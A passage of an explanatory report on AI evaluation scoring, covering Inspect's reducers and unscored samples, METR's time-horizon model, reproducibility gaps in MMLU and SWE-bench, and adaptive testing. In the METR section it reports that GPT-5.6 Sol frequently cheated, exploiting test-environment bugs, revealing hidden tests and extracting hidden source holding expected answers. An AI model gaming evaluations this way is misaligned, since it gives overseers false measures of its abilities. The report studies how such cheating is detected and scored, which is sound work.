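| `mean` | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Success on a single attempt |
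| `pass_at_4` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | At least one success in four attempts |
| `pass_k_4` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | Success on all four attempts |
| `majority` | 1 | Unscored | 0 | 0.50 | The result of more than half the attempts, where there is one |

All four figures are correct summaries of the same work. The second suits someone who can check four candidate solutions and keep one that works. The third suits a company whose customers each get one attempt and expect it to succeed every time. The fourth matches the mean only by coincidence, because it leaves out sample B and averages the other two. Inspect can compute metrics with several reducers in one run, so reporting more than one figure takes almost no extra work.

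The number of epochs can change what a reducer measures. When a user overrides the number of epochs, Inspect keeps the task's reducer. The reducer `at_least_2`, for example, gives a sample full marks if at least two attempts succeed. If a model succeeds on 20% of independent attempts, its expected score is about 18% with four epochs and about 50% with eight. A user who doubles the epochs only to get a more precise result would nearly triple the expected score. The choice of how many epochs to run belongs to activity selection, so a change in that process alters the meaning of a rule in another.

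Inspect uses the same reducers to combine several graders' grades for one response. If three grader models disagree, `mode` picks the most common grade. This is response processing, because the result is still an observation about one response. With `majority`, if two graders disagree, the response gets no score and is left out of the average.

### Wrong, unscored and failed samples

An average depends on which samples it includes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes between model, grader and software failures, and Inspect treats them differently.

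| What happened | What Inspect records | Does the sample count in the average? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answered wrongly or ignored the required format | Incorrect | Yes, as 0 |
| The model produced nothing to grade | No answer, if the scorer detects it | Yes, as 0 |
| A grader model's reply contained no readable verdict | Unscored | No |
| The scoring code crashed | An error | No |
| The scorer doesn't apply to this kind of sample | No score | No |

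In the Institute's example, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict from a grader. The accuracy is 1/2, because only the first two samples count. By default the first error stops a run, so the user must have allowed this one to continue.

Suppose the third sample had failed while the model was still working, and the user had turned on `score_on_error`. Inspect would grade whatever the model had produced so far. If the scorer marked that incorrect, the accuracy would fall to 1/3, although the other three samples were unchanged.

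It is reasonable not to blame the model for a broken grader, but leaving out the ungraded samples is harmless only if they resemble the rest. Suppose a grader marks 60 of 100 responses correct and 20 incorrect, and gives no readable verdict on the other 20. Inspect reports 75% (60 of 80). The true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and if the grader has most trouble with confused answers, the true figure is probably nearer 60%.

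Inspect reports how many samples went unscored, which would reveal the problem in that example. But this count can miss unscored epochs when each sample is run more than once. If a sample has one correct epoch and one unscored epoch, the default reducer ignores the unscored one and gives the sample a 1, so Inspect counts the sample as scored. A user has to look at the individual epochs to find the missing score.

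A grading failure can also change the work product. If a grader's API request fails and the user has enabled retries for errors, Inspect may rerun the whole sample and grade a new response from the model. An unreadable verdict from the grader doesn't trigger a retry, so the original response stays in place.

### METR's time horizon as a scoring model

METR uses a statistical model, rather than an average, to combine its observations. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts that an AI model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the AI model works.

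The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a second to more than 20 hours of human work. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt is a pass or a fail. A post of March 2026 by METR (2026) sets out how these observations become a time horizon. In a slightly rearranged form, the probability of success is

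p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 hours and β = 1, the AI model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. With β = 2 and the same h, it should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks.

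METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because some tasks are very similar, it groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

In the four-process architecture, the passes and failures are observations, and the fitted h and β form the scoring record. The human times and family weights are the task data that summary scoring needs. Human time is used as the measure of difficulty, which item response theory estimates as a parameter. METR uses experts' completion times where it can and estimates otherwise, so errors in these times can shift a model's horizon even if every grade is right.

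A model's time horizon can fall when its results on short tasks improve. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few real failures there flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point toward longer tasks.

METR's correction of 3 March 2026 affected the same slope by removing a penalty from the fitting procedure. The penalty had pulled β towards zero and made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally changed those of earlier models less.

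Only the modelling appears to have changed. METR describes the correction only as a change to the curve fitting, and the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists nothing else for that date. METR doesn't say that the runs and grades stayed the same, but it mentions no new ones. It publishes its data and analysis code, so an outsider could check by running both versions of the curve fitting on the same observations.

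METR's January 2026 revision was much harder to interpret. METR (2026) increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, updated the human times of 26 tasks, and changed or removed others, in some cases because their scoring functions had errors. It also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes. These changes affected all four processes, so METR had to run extra comparisons to find out how much the new software mattered. It concluded that the task changes and random variation between runs explained most of the difference.

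### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

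| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Process that applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Response processing |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Summary scoring |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Response processing |

Assigning the rules to processes is an interpretation, but METR's procedure supports it for the standard rule. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, then human reviewers check those runs and settle any grade changes before METR fits the curve. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure therefore changes the observation. Counting it as a success also sets the observation, by accepting the pass the model obtained. Discarding it affects which observations METR fits the curve to, not whether the attempt passed.

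Each treatment has a problem. Counting cheating as failure denies a model credit for a task that it could have solved honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for reading an answer instead of working it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The interval around the resulting 71-hour estimate is so wide that the estimate means very little.

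METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It considers its task suite unreliable above 16 hours, and no task in it is longer than 30 hours, so the two larger figures are extrapolations. Even so, changing the rule for cheating made the largest figure more than 20 times the smallest, while correcting the curve-fitting error in March changed recent values by at most a fifth.

Presentation also contributes to the problem. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might have led to fewer disputed attempts, but they would also have changed the test slightly.

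### Why not let users combine any scorer with any metric?

Binding metrics to a scorer prevents meaningless combinations. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a scorer's metrics have to support the type of value it returns. For example, `ci_wilson()` calculates a confidence interval for results that are either right or wrong, so it shouldn't be used for a scorer that returns the fraction of expected words in a response. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between graders, needs each grader's rating and can't be calculated from the average rating. If an author supplies suitable metrics with a scorer, other users don't have to know which metrics are compatible with it.

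That is a good argument for sensible defaults, but binding solves only part of the problem. The reducer comes from the task or the user's settings, so it can still turn "pass" into 0 before the metric is computed, even when the same author carefully chose both the scorer and the metric. Binding a scorer to accuracy also doesn't settle whether the result in the twelve-attempt example should be 0.50 or 0.67. Both reducers are valid for right-or-wrong grades, and the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

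A safer separation would require each scorer to declare whether it returns right or wrong, an ordered rating, a quantity or one of a list of categories, and each reducer and metric to declare which of these it accepts. The harness could then reject an unsuitable combination before the run starts, and stop at an unknown label instead of treating it as a zero. Scorers could still suggest default metrics.

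Inspect already has parts of such a system. A metric can declare that it needs either one combined score per sample or the separate score from every epoch. `aggregate()` applies a metric to one named value from a scorer that returns several. If that value is missing, it raises an error unless the author has chosen to skip the sample or count the value as zero. The default conversion of "no answer" doesn't require the author to make that choice.

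Graders would also need to record each fact separately. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they could record whether an attempt passed the tests as one observation and whether reviewers considered it cheating as another. The three treatments would then become rules for summary scoring, and anyone with the observations could calculate all three horizons without reviewing the attempts again. Reviewers' judgments about what counts as cheating would still affect two of the three results.

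Scorer authors can test whether grading is separate from computing the final score before any harness enforces it. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that metrics and scorers avoid depending on each other's details as far as possible, and suggests checking this by running an evaluation with a different but compatible metric or reducer. This takes little effort, but a run can finish without an error and still produce the wrong score. The "pass" scorer would give zero with either `mean` or `pass_at_4`, so the test should include a response whose correct score the author already knows.

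## What would separating the processes gain for reproducibility?

Reproducing a score can mean recomputing it from the stored observations, re-scoring the stored work products, or running the test again. Recomputing repeats only summary scoring. Re-scoring also repeats response processing, and rerunning the test repeats everything, including the model's work.

Recomputing and re-scoring don't require the model under test, so they are usually much cheaper than a rerun. They also hold the model's answers fixed, so any change in the score must come from the grading or the calculation. But they only work if the harness saved the data they need when it ran the test.

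| Aim | What the harness has to save | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Every observation with its sample and epoch, including missing grades; any task weights; the reducer and metric | Would the ranking change if unreadable answers counted as wrong? |
| Re-score | The full work product, the answer key or tests, and the grader's code; for a grader model, also its version, prompt and settings | Did the grader reject correct answers? |
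| Rerun | The list of samples, exact prompts, tools, sandbox image and limits; the participant's version and sampling settings | Would the model do as well a second time? |

Each row of the table adds to the ones above it. An Inspect log covers most of the table. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log includes the sample identifiers, the task's version, the versions of installed packages, and the revision of the source code, with a warning if someone had edited the code since that revision. If a user changes a setting during the run, the log keeps both the original value and the change. It names the sandbox's configuration file and lists the files copied in, so a rerun also requires the files themselves.

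Inspect can recompute metrics after someone corrects a score, and it keeps the old score with the editor's reason. The command `inspect log exclude`, described in UK AISI's *inspect log*, removes a sample from the metrics without changing its transcript.

Recomputing published scores can resolve some disagreements between them. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of perplexity, a measure of text prediction (lower is better). For Llama-2-7B, one evaluation program reports 5.47 and another 8.79. Both programs find the same total error, but one divides it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. Anyone with both counts can convert one figure into the other.

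### Three versions of MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the LLaMA models scored much lower there than in the LLaMA paper. The leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the original MMLU code. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares these two versions and HELM's on the same eight models. Four of the models scored lower with lm-evaluation-harness than with either of the other versions.

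| Model | Original code (%) | HELM (%) | lm-evaluation-harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B ranked first with the original code and HELM, but Falcon-40B ranked above it in lm-evaluation-harness. That harness lowered the LLaMA models' scores but raised the score of GPT-NeoX-20B, which was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

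The prompts differed slightly. Those in the original code and HELM began with a sentence naming the subject, but lm-evaluation-harness left that sentence out. HELM and lm-evaluation-harness put "Question:" before the question, and lm-evaluation-harness also put "Choices:" before the options.

The answer-scoring rules differed more. The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as its answer. HELM had the model generate text and checked whether it produced the right letter, so a model that generated an irrelevant word got no credit, even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three. lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text of each option.

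Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring rule separately, so we can't tell from its figures exactly how much each contributed. However, the original code and HELM differed by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models, even though they use different scoring rules. The large gaps appeared only with lm-evaluation-harness, the only one that scored complete answers, added "Choices:" to the prompt and omitted the subject. Scoring complete answers is the more likely cause, but testing that would require running one scoring rule with the other's prompt.

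Better records would have helped answer only part of the question. If a harness had saved the probability of every possible next token, someone could have applied the original rule and something close to HELM's to the same run. They couldn't have applied the rule from lm-evaluation-harness, because it uses the probability of a complete answer, which requires further requests to the model. After volunteers changed lm-evaluation-harness to match the original code, Hugging Face had to run every model on the leaderboard again.

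Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported that developers were still publishing MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompts. In response, it used simple, uniform prompts and published all raw prompts and predictions, so outsiders could at least regrade its results.

### How far the gaps persist

Three years after the MMLU case, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found similar gaps when they ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when it had to write its answer and 86.6% when the harness compared the probabilities of the options. Qwen3.6 fell from 85.9% to 59.2% with the same change. Most models' scores changed far less, with a median change of 2.8 points among the eight affected.

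Berriche and colleagues distinguish analyses that reuse stored outputs from those that need new ones, so their largest effects can be sorted by aim.

On a task about the causes of software vulnerabilities, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark leaves unreadable answers out of the average, so the model scored 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%, and this only requires recomputing the average. On another benchmark, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Changing that rule requires re-scoring the outputs.

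Other faults prevented the models from producing answers. One benchmark set the output to stop at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so its output ended before it gave an answer. Another benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The benchmark then graded the error messages, a few of which happened to contain the right letter, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. A stored log would have revealed both problems, but only a new run could fix them.

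These are the worst cases from an audit that was looking for faults, and Berriche and colleagues caution that the rates may not apply outside cybersecurity. But comparable gaps appear elsewhere. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports that scores from different evaluation packages spanned 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. It doesn't attribute the whole span to the software, because each package grades a different kind of answer. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro with two scaffolds.

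Missing documentation makes these gaps hard to close. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of their eight benchmarks and couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who maintain more than 70 evaluations for Inspect, describe the same difficulty in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). They check that each new version comes within 5% of the published result, but deviations are fairly common because the original authors often don't publish details such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are.

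Records for individual items make it easier to find out why two runs differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each item's score with the official one. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun had used different items because a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, which is a difference in activity selection. On another, the official outputs of Pythia, an open model, were empty, which points to a fault in presentation. On a third, the two runs agreed on about 92% of items, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the model's answers. Average scores alone would have left all three differences unexplained.

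### Dividing a gap between two labs

Suppose labs A and B give the same model the same 500 questions, and A reports 62% correct while B reports 54%. Both labs stored the model's outputs, so each can also run its grader on the other lab's outputs.

| | A's grader | B's grader |
|---|---|---|
| A's outputs | 62 | 59 |
| B's outputs | 58 | 54 |

Switching from A's grader to B's lowers the score by 3 points on A's outputs and by 4 on B's. Grading therefore explains 3 to 4 of the 8 points. Since the questions are the same, the other 4 to 5 come from presentation and randomness in the model's answers.

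The grader's effect is a range because it depends on the outputs being graded. Perhaps B's prompt produces more answers in a format that B's grader can't parse. If the labs need a single figure, they can average the two ends of the range and attribute 3.5 points to grading, but the range is more informative.

The individual grades can also be used to check whether sampling alone could explain the rest. Suppose that, under A's grader, the two sets of outputs get different grades on 60 questions, with A's output right on 40 and B's on 20. This produces the 4-point difference between 62 and 58. If the labs had presented the questions identically, the 60 should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. So presentation probably had some effect.

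Without the individual grades, the labs would have to treat the two runs as independent. Pairing the grades by question cuts the 95% margin of error on the difference from about 6 points to about 3. Abbas and colleagues recommend this method for comparing models because it removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

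To measure the effect of presentation more precisely, B would have to run the model with A's prompts and settings, preferably several times.

### What re-scoring could repair in SWE-bench

OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks in 2026, and the faults it found need different repairs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

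In about 49 of those, the tests reject correct solutions because they require particular implementation details. One problem asks for a program to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution with a different function name fails. If someone rewrote the tests to check only the program's behaviour, they could regrade the stored patches without running any model. Correcting these problems alone could raise a model's score by as much as 10 points.

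Re-scoring with better tests works because SWE-bench doesn't show models the tests, so better tests would not have changed what the model wrote. If an agent had received a verdict after each submission, a corrected verdict might have led it to stop earlier or try something else, and re-scoring couldn't reproduce that.

In another 26 or so problems, the tests check for things the description doesn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three. Removing the extra tests would only require re-scoring, while adding the other two bugs to the description would require a new run, because the model was never asked to fix them. OpenAI's terms for this category reflect the same choice. In February it called the category "wide tests", which puts the fault in response processing. By the time of its SWE-bench Pro audit,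 it had renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which puts the fault in presentation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and stored attempts. After closer review, investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is faulty and has withdrawn its recommendation.

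| Fault in SWE-bench Pro | Can re-scoring repair it? | When is a new run necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Yes, with tests that accept any working solution | Not for this fault |
| Tests that miss incomplete solutions | Yes, with additional tests | Not for this fault |
| Underspecified prompts | Yes, by dropping the unstated requirement | If the requirement is to stay |
| Misleading prompts | Rarely | To learn what the model does with a correct prompt |

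The fault in the first row raises scores, and the fault in the second row lowers them. OpenAI's February audit was unlikely to find many tests that let incomplete solutions through, because it only looked at problems o3 tended to fail. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers judged such tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

If a task's prompt is misleading, the model may have followed it exactly. Keeping the tests would then penalise the model for following instructions, while changing them to accept its output would give credit for the wrong behaviour. Until someone reruns the task with a better prompt, the simplest option is to exclude it and recompute the average. Removing all 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken would leave 482, which may differ in difficulty from the full set.

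No form of reproduction fully corrects for contamination, where a model has seen the test material in training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's solutions or problem statements. With fairer tests, a model would no longer gain by remembering the name `get_annotation`, but one that remembers the whole solution would still pass, in the old run and in any new one.

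### Versions of the test

A rerun only repeats a test if its parts are still the same, and some parts change while keeping the same name. Inspect's default sandbox uses the container image `python:3.12-bookworm`. AISI points out that the publisher can attach that name to an updated image at any time. Users can avoid this by specifying the image's digest, a code calculated from its contents, but they then have to change the digest themselves to get security updates.

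Grader models are a bigger problem because users often can't keep a copy. *JudgeArena* (2026) lists the models that several benchmarks use to grade conversations. Arena-Hard v0.1 relies on `gpt-4-1106-preview`, a 2023 preview version, and MT-Bench specifies only "gpt-4". Arena-Hard v2.0 uses one grader by default and another for its official leaderboard. If a provider withdraws the grader, nobody can add a new participant to the old results under the same rule. Someone who has the old work products can still regrade all of them with a new grader and compare every participant on the new scale. Doing this while the old grader is still available would let users see how much the change of grader matters.

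A benchmark's name can also cover more than one version. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems in its evaluations and substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Inspect's task version number helps, but a single number doesn't show which process changed. Task authors could number the parts separately. If only the metric's number changed, users would know to recompute the metric. A new number for the grader would mean re-scoring, and a new number for the prompt, tools or sandbox would mean a new run. METR's January 2026 revision, which changed all four processes together, would still have needed a rerun, but readers would have seen why.

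Results from different harnesses also need a common format before anyone can compare them. Batzner and colleagues created one, with programs that convert results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. By May 2026 their repository contained more than 200,000 results that had arrived in 31 formats. Each record describes who ran the test, the model, the settings and the meaning of each metric, including whether a lower score is better. An optional second file holds the prompts, outputs and scores for individual items. The main file is enough to compare results, but users need the item scores to recalculate a result and the outputs to score the items again.

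A common format can't supply information that nobody recorded. The field for the inference platform, the service that ran the model, is empty or marked unknown in 98% of the repository's results. When each source format is given equal weight, the temperature is present only 23% of the time. Batzner and colleagues can therefore detect many disagreements that they can't explain.

### Hosted models, random answers and leaks

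Even perfect records may not make a rerun possible. Many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, and *AllSummedUp* (2025), a French paper on evaluating summaries, warns that providers can withdraw a model, making later reproduction impossible. Berriche and colleagues advise evaluators to report a hosted model's exact identifier and the time of the run. These details identify what they tested but don't make it available again. With open models, evaluators can keep both the model's files and the software that runs them. The software matters because frameworks can format the same conversation differently or apply different sampling settings, as *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) notes.

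The model's answers also vary from run to run. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) points to studies showing that they can vary even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model choose its most probable output every time. A rerun should therefore aim for a score within a stated margin of the original, which usually takes several epochs. Abbas and colleagues choose the number by running 100 random samples ten times each. They calculate the average variance in scores between epochs of the same sample, and the variance between the samples' mean scores. They then choose K, the number of epochs, so that the first variance divided by K is much smaller than the second. If the variances were 0.10 and 0.12, one epoch would be too few, while ten would reduce the first to 0.01. But ten epochs cost ten times as much as one, and these maintainers often limit a check to $100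 or to 10–20% of the dataset.

Storing the work products costs money too. UK AISI's *Log Files* mentions logs of several gigabytes. An agent sends the whole conversation so far with each request, so a log that stores every request in full grows with the square of the number of requests. Inspect now stores repeated messages only once and compresses the rest, which makes logs for typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller. By default, it keeps the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for errors. Storage is still likely to be cheap compared with rerunning the evaluations. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting the extra expense of agents.

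Publishing the work products is riskier than storing them, because they can reveal the test. An Inspect log holds each sample's input next to its target, so posting the whole log also publishes the answer key. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published benchmarks and adding marker strings so developers can filter the material out of training data. Berriche and colleagues share their overall scores and settings through the common format but withhold the questions.

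Evaluators could publish the grades under sample identifiers, without any of the text, and give only approved researchers access to the transcripts. Anyone could recompute the score and make paired comparisons, but only the approved researchers could check whether the grades were right. Abbas and colleagues want the field to set up a trusted database of evaluation results and a shared protocol for access to private tests. Until something like that exists, each group must decide whom to trust with its transcripts.

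## How does adaptive testing of AI systems work, and how much does it save?

An adaptive test uses its early results to skip samples and repeats that would add little to the score's precision. This requires summary scoring to send a message back to activity selection, a step most harnesses leave out.

Activity selection can use the current scoring record to choose the next task, to decide when to stop, or both. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, treats the two decisions separately. Choosing well requires knowing how difficult each task is before the model attempts it, while stopping requires only the results so far and a rule for when they are good enough.

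### How much one task can reveal

Most methods for choosing tasks rely on item response theory. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a participant succeeds at a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the participant's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the participant succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. (METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.)

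A task's information about θ is a²P(1 − P). Information from separate tasks adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

Suppose a model has an ability of 0 and every task has a discrimination of 1.5. The model succeeds half the time on a task of difficulty 0, so that task gives 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56 units of information. A task of difficulty 2 gives only 0.10 units, because the model succeeds about 5% of the time and the evaluator could have predicted most of the failures. A standard error of 0.3 requires 1/0.3² = 11.1 units, so the evaluator needs about 20 tasks of difficulty 0 or 110 of difficulty 2.

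Discrimination matters even more, because the formula squares it. At the ideal difficulty, a task with half the discrimination gives a quarter of the information, so reaching the same precision would take about 80 such tasks.

The evaluator doesn't know θ at the start, so the test begins with a guess. Each step picks the most informative remaining task for the current estimate, then updates the estimate after the answer. HELM's adaptive mode matches difficulty to estimated ability, which is the same rule when all questions discriminate equally well.

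### Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS

tinyBenchmarks (Polo and colleagues, 2024), an early use of item response theory to shorten AI benchmarks, gave every model the same 100 or so questions from each benchmark and estimated the full score from the answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) made the test adaptive in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* by choosing questions based on the model being tested. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, then tried the method on training checkpoints from six other models.

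Their experiment changed summary scoring and activity selection one at a time. Lower is better for both rank error and fluctuation. The rank error in the table is the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks meant to test the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score moved up and down between checkpoints.

| Method | Process changed | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
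|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percent correct | None | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | Summary scoring | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | Summary scoring and activity selection | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, choosing them adaptively hardly improved the ranks, but it more than halved the fluctuation. Results from tinyBenchmarks' 100 questions fluctuated more than those from a random sample of the same size (30.5 against 19.8). Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. On average, a random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

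ATLAS, a system from the University of Notre Dame, also has a rule for when to stop. It gives each model between 30 and 500 questions and stops when the standard error falls below a threshold. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated it on more than 3,000 models and added a third parameter to the formula to account for the chance that a weak model gets the answer right anyway. The table compares results at the strictest threshold, 0.1, with those from 100 random questions. Errors are average differences from the result on the full set of questions.

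| Benchmark | Questions ATLAS used | Error in ability, ATLAS | Error in ability, 100 random | Error in percent correct, ATLAS | Error in percent correct, 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

ATLAS skipped more than 99% of the 5,600 HellaSwag questions in this study. A random sample of 100 questions skips 98% and estimated percent correct nearly as well, so most of the saving comes from the length of the benchmark. Adaptive selection used 30 to 60 fewer questions per model than the random sample and estimated ability better.

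The standard error that ATLAS uses for stopping can also be too low. If it were 0.1, the average error in the ability estimates should be about 0.08. The error on TruthfulQA was close to that, but the error on the other two benchmarks was about twice as large. Part of the gap may come from the reference values, which Li and colleagues calculated with a different estimator.

Estimated ability also differs from percent correct. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the hard questions. Li and colleagues found that rankings by ability were more stable. When they randomly split WinoGrande's questions into halves, the rankings from the two halves correlated at 0.981 for ability and 0.943 for percent correct.

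### Old item banks and leaked tasks

An item bank records how hard each task was for the models used to calibrate it. To test whether a bank stays accurate for newer models, Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and used it to test 322 later ones. With the strictest threshold, the average error in ability was 0.084 when they split the models at random and 0.126 when they split them by date. The error in percent correct rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points, an increase many users could tolerate.

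Accuracy suffers more when the model being tested is much stronger than the models used for fitting. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) took several methods that choose a fixed subset of questions, fitted them on results from weaker models, and applied them to the strongest 30%. All but one did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions, and the exception was not clearly better. These methods aren't adaptive, but they depend on past results in much the same way as adaptive tests. Anyone testing a new frontier model has this problem, because it is probably stronger than every model in the bank.

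Hofmann and colleagues explain why the difficulty scale has an upper limit. All the questions that no calibration model answered correctly get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model reaches these questions quickly, and the test doesn't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. They recommend updating the question bank regularly, but that means running current models on many questions, which adaptive testing is supposed to avoid. Updating is worthwhile only if enough later evaluations use the bank.

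A bank also becomes inaccurate when its tasks leak into training data, because the recorded difficulty is too high for a model that has seen the answers. In the earlier example, a model of ability 0 had a 5% chance of solving a task of difficulty 2, while a model of ability 2 would have a 50% chance. A correct answer therefore raises the odds of ability 2 over ability 0 tenfold, even if the model only remembered it. The test then moves to harder tasks, and if those have leaked too, the ability estimate keeps rising.

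ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative questions instead of always taking the best, a partial safeguard taken from human testing. Any two models' tests had 11% to 23% of their questions in common, and item exposure, the share of tests in which a question appears, stayed below 12%. This helps with a private question bank, because a developer who hosts the model sees only a few of the questions in each test, but it can't help if the whole benchmark is already public.

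### Safety benchmarks and the assumption of one ability

The two-parameter model gives each participant a single ability. Hofmann and colleagues also tried using several abilities, or one ability across all six benchmarks, but using one ability for each benchmark worked better.

Safety is a harder case because a model may refuse direct requests for harmful help and still be easy to manipulate through text hidden in a document. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). They calibrated it on some of the models and checked how closely its ranking of ten others matched the ranking from the full benchmark. The table shows how many prompts adaptive selection needed for a rank correlation of 0.90, and how well random selection did with the same number.

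| Benchmark | All prompts | Prompts needed | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, best random method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
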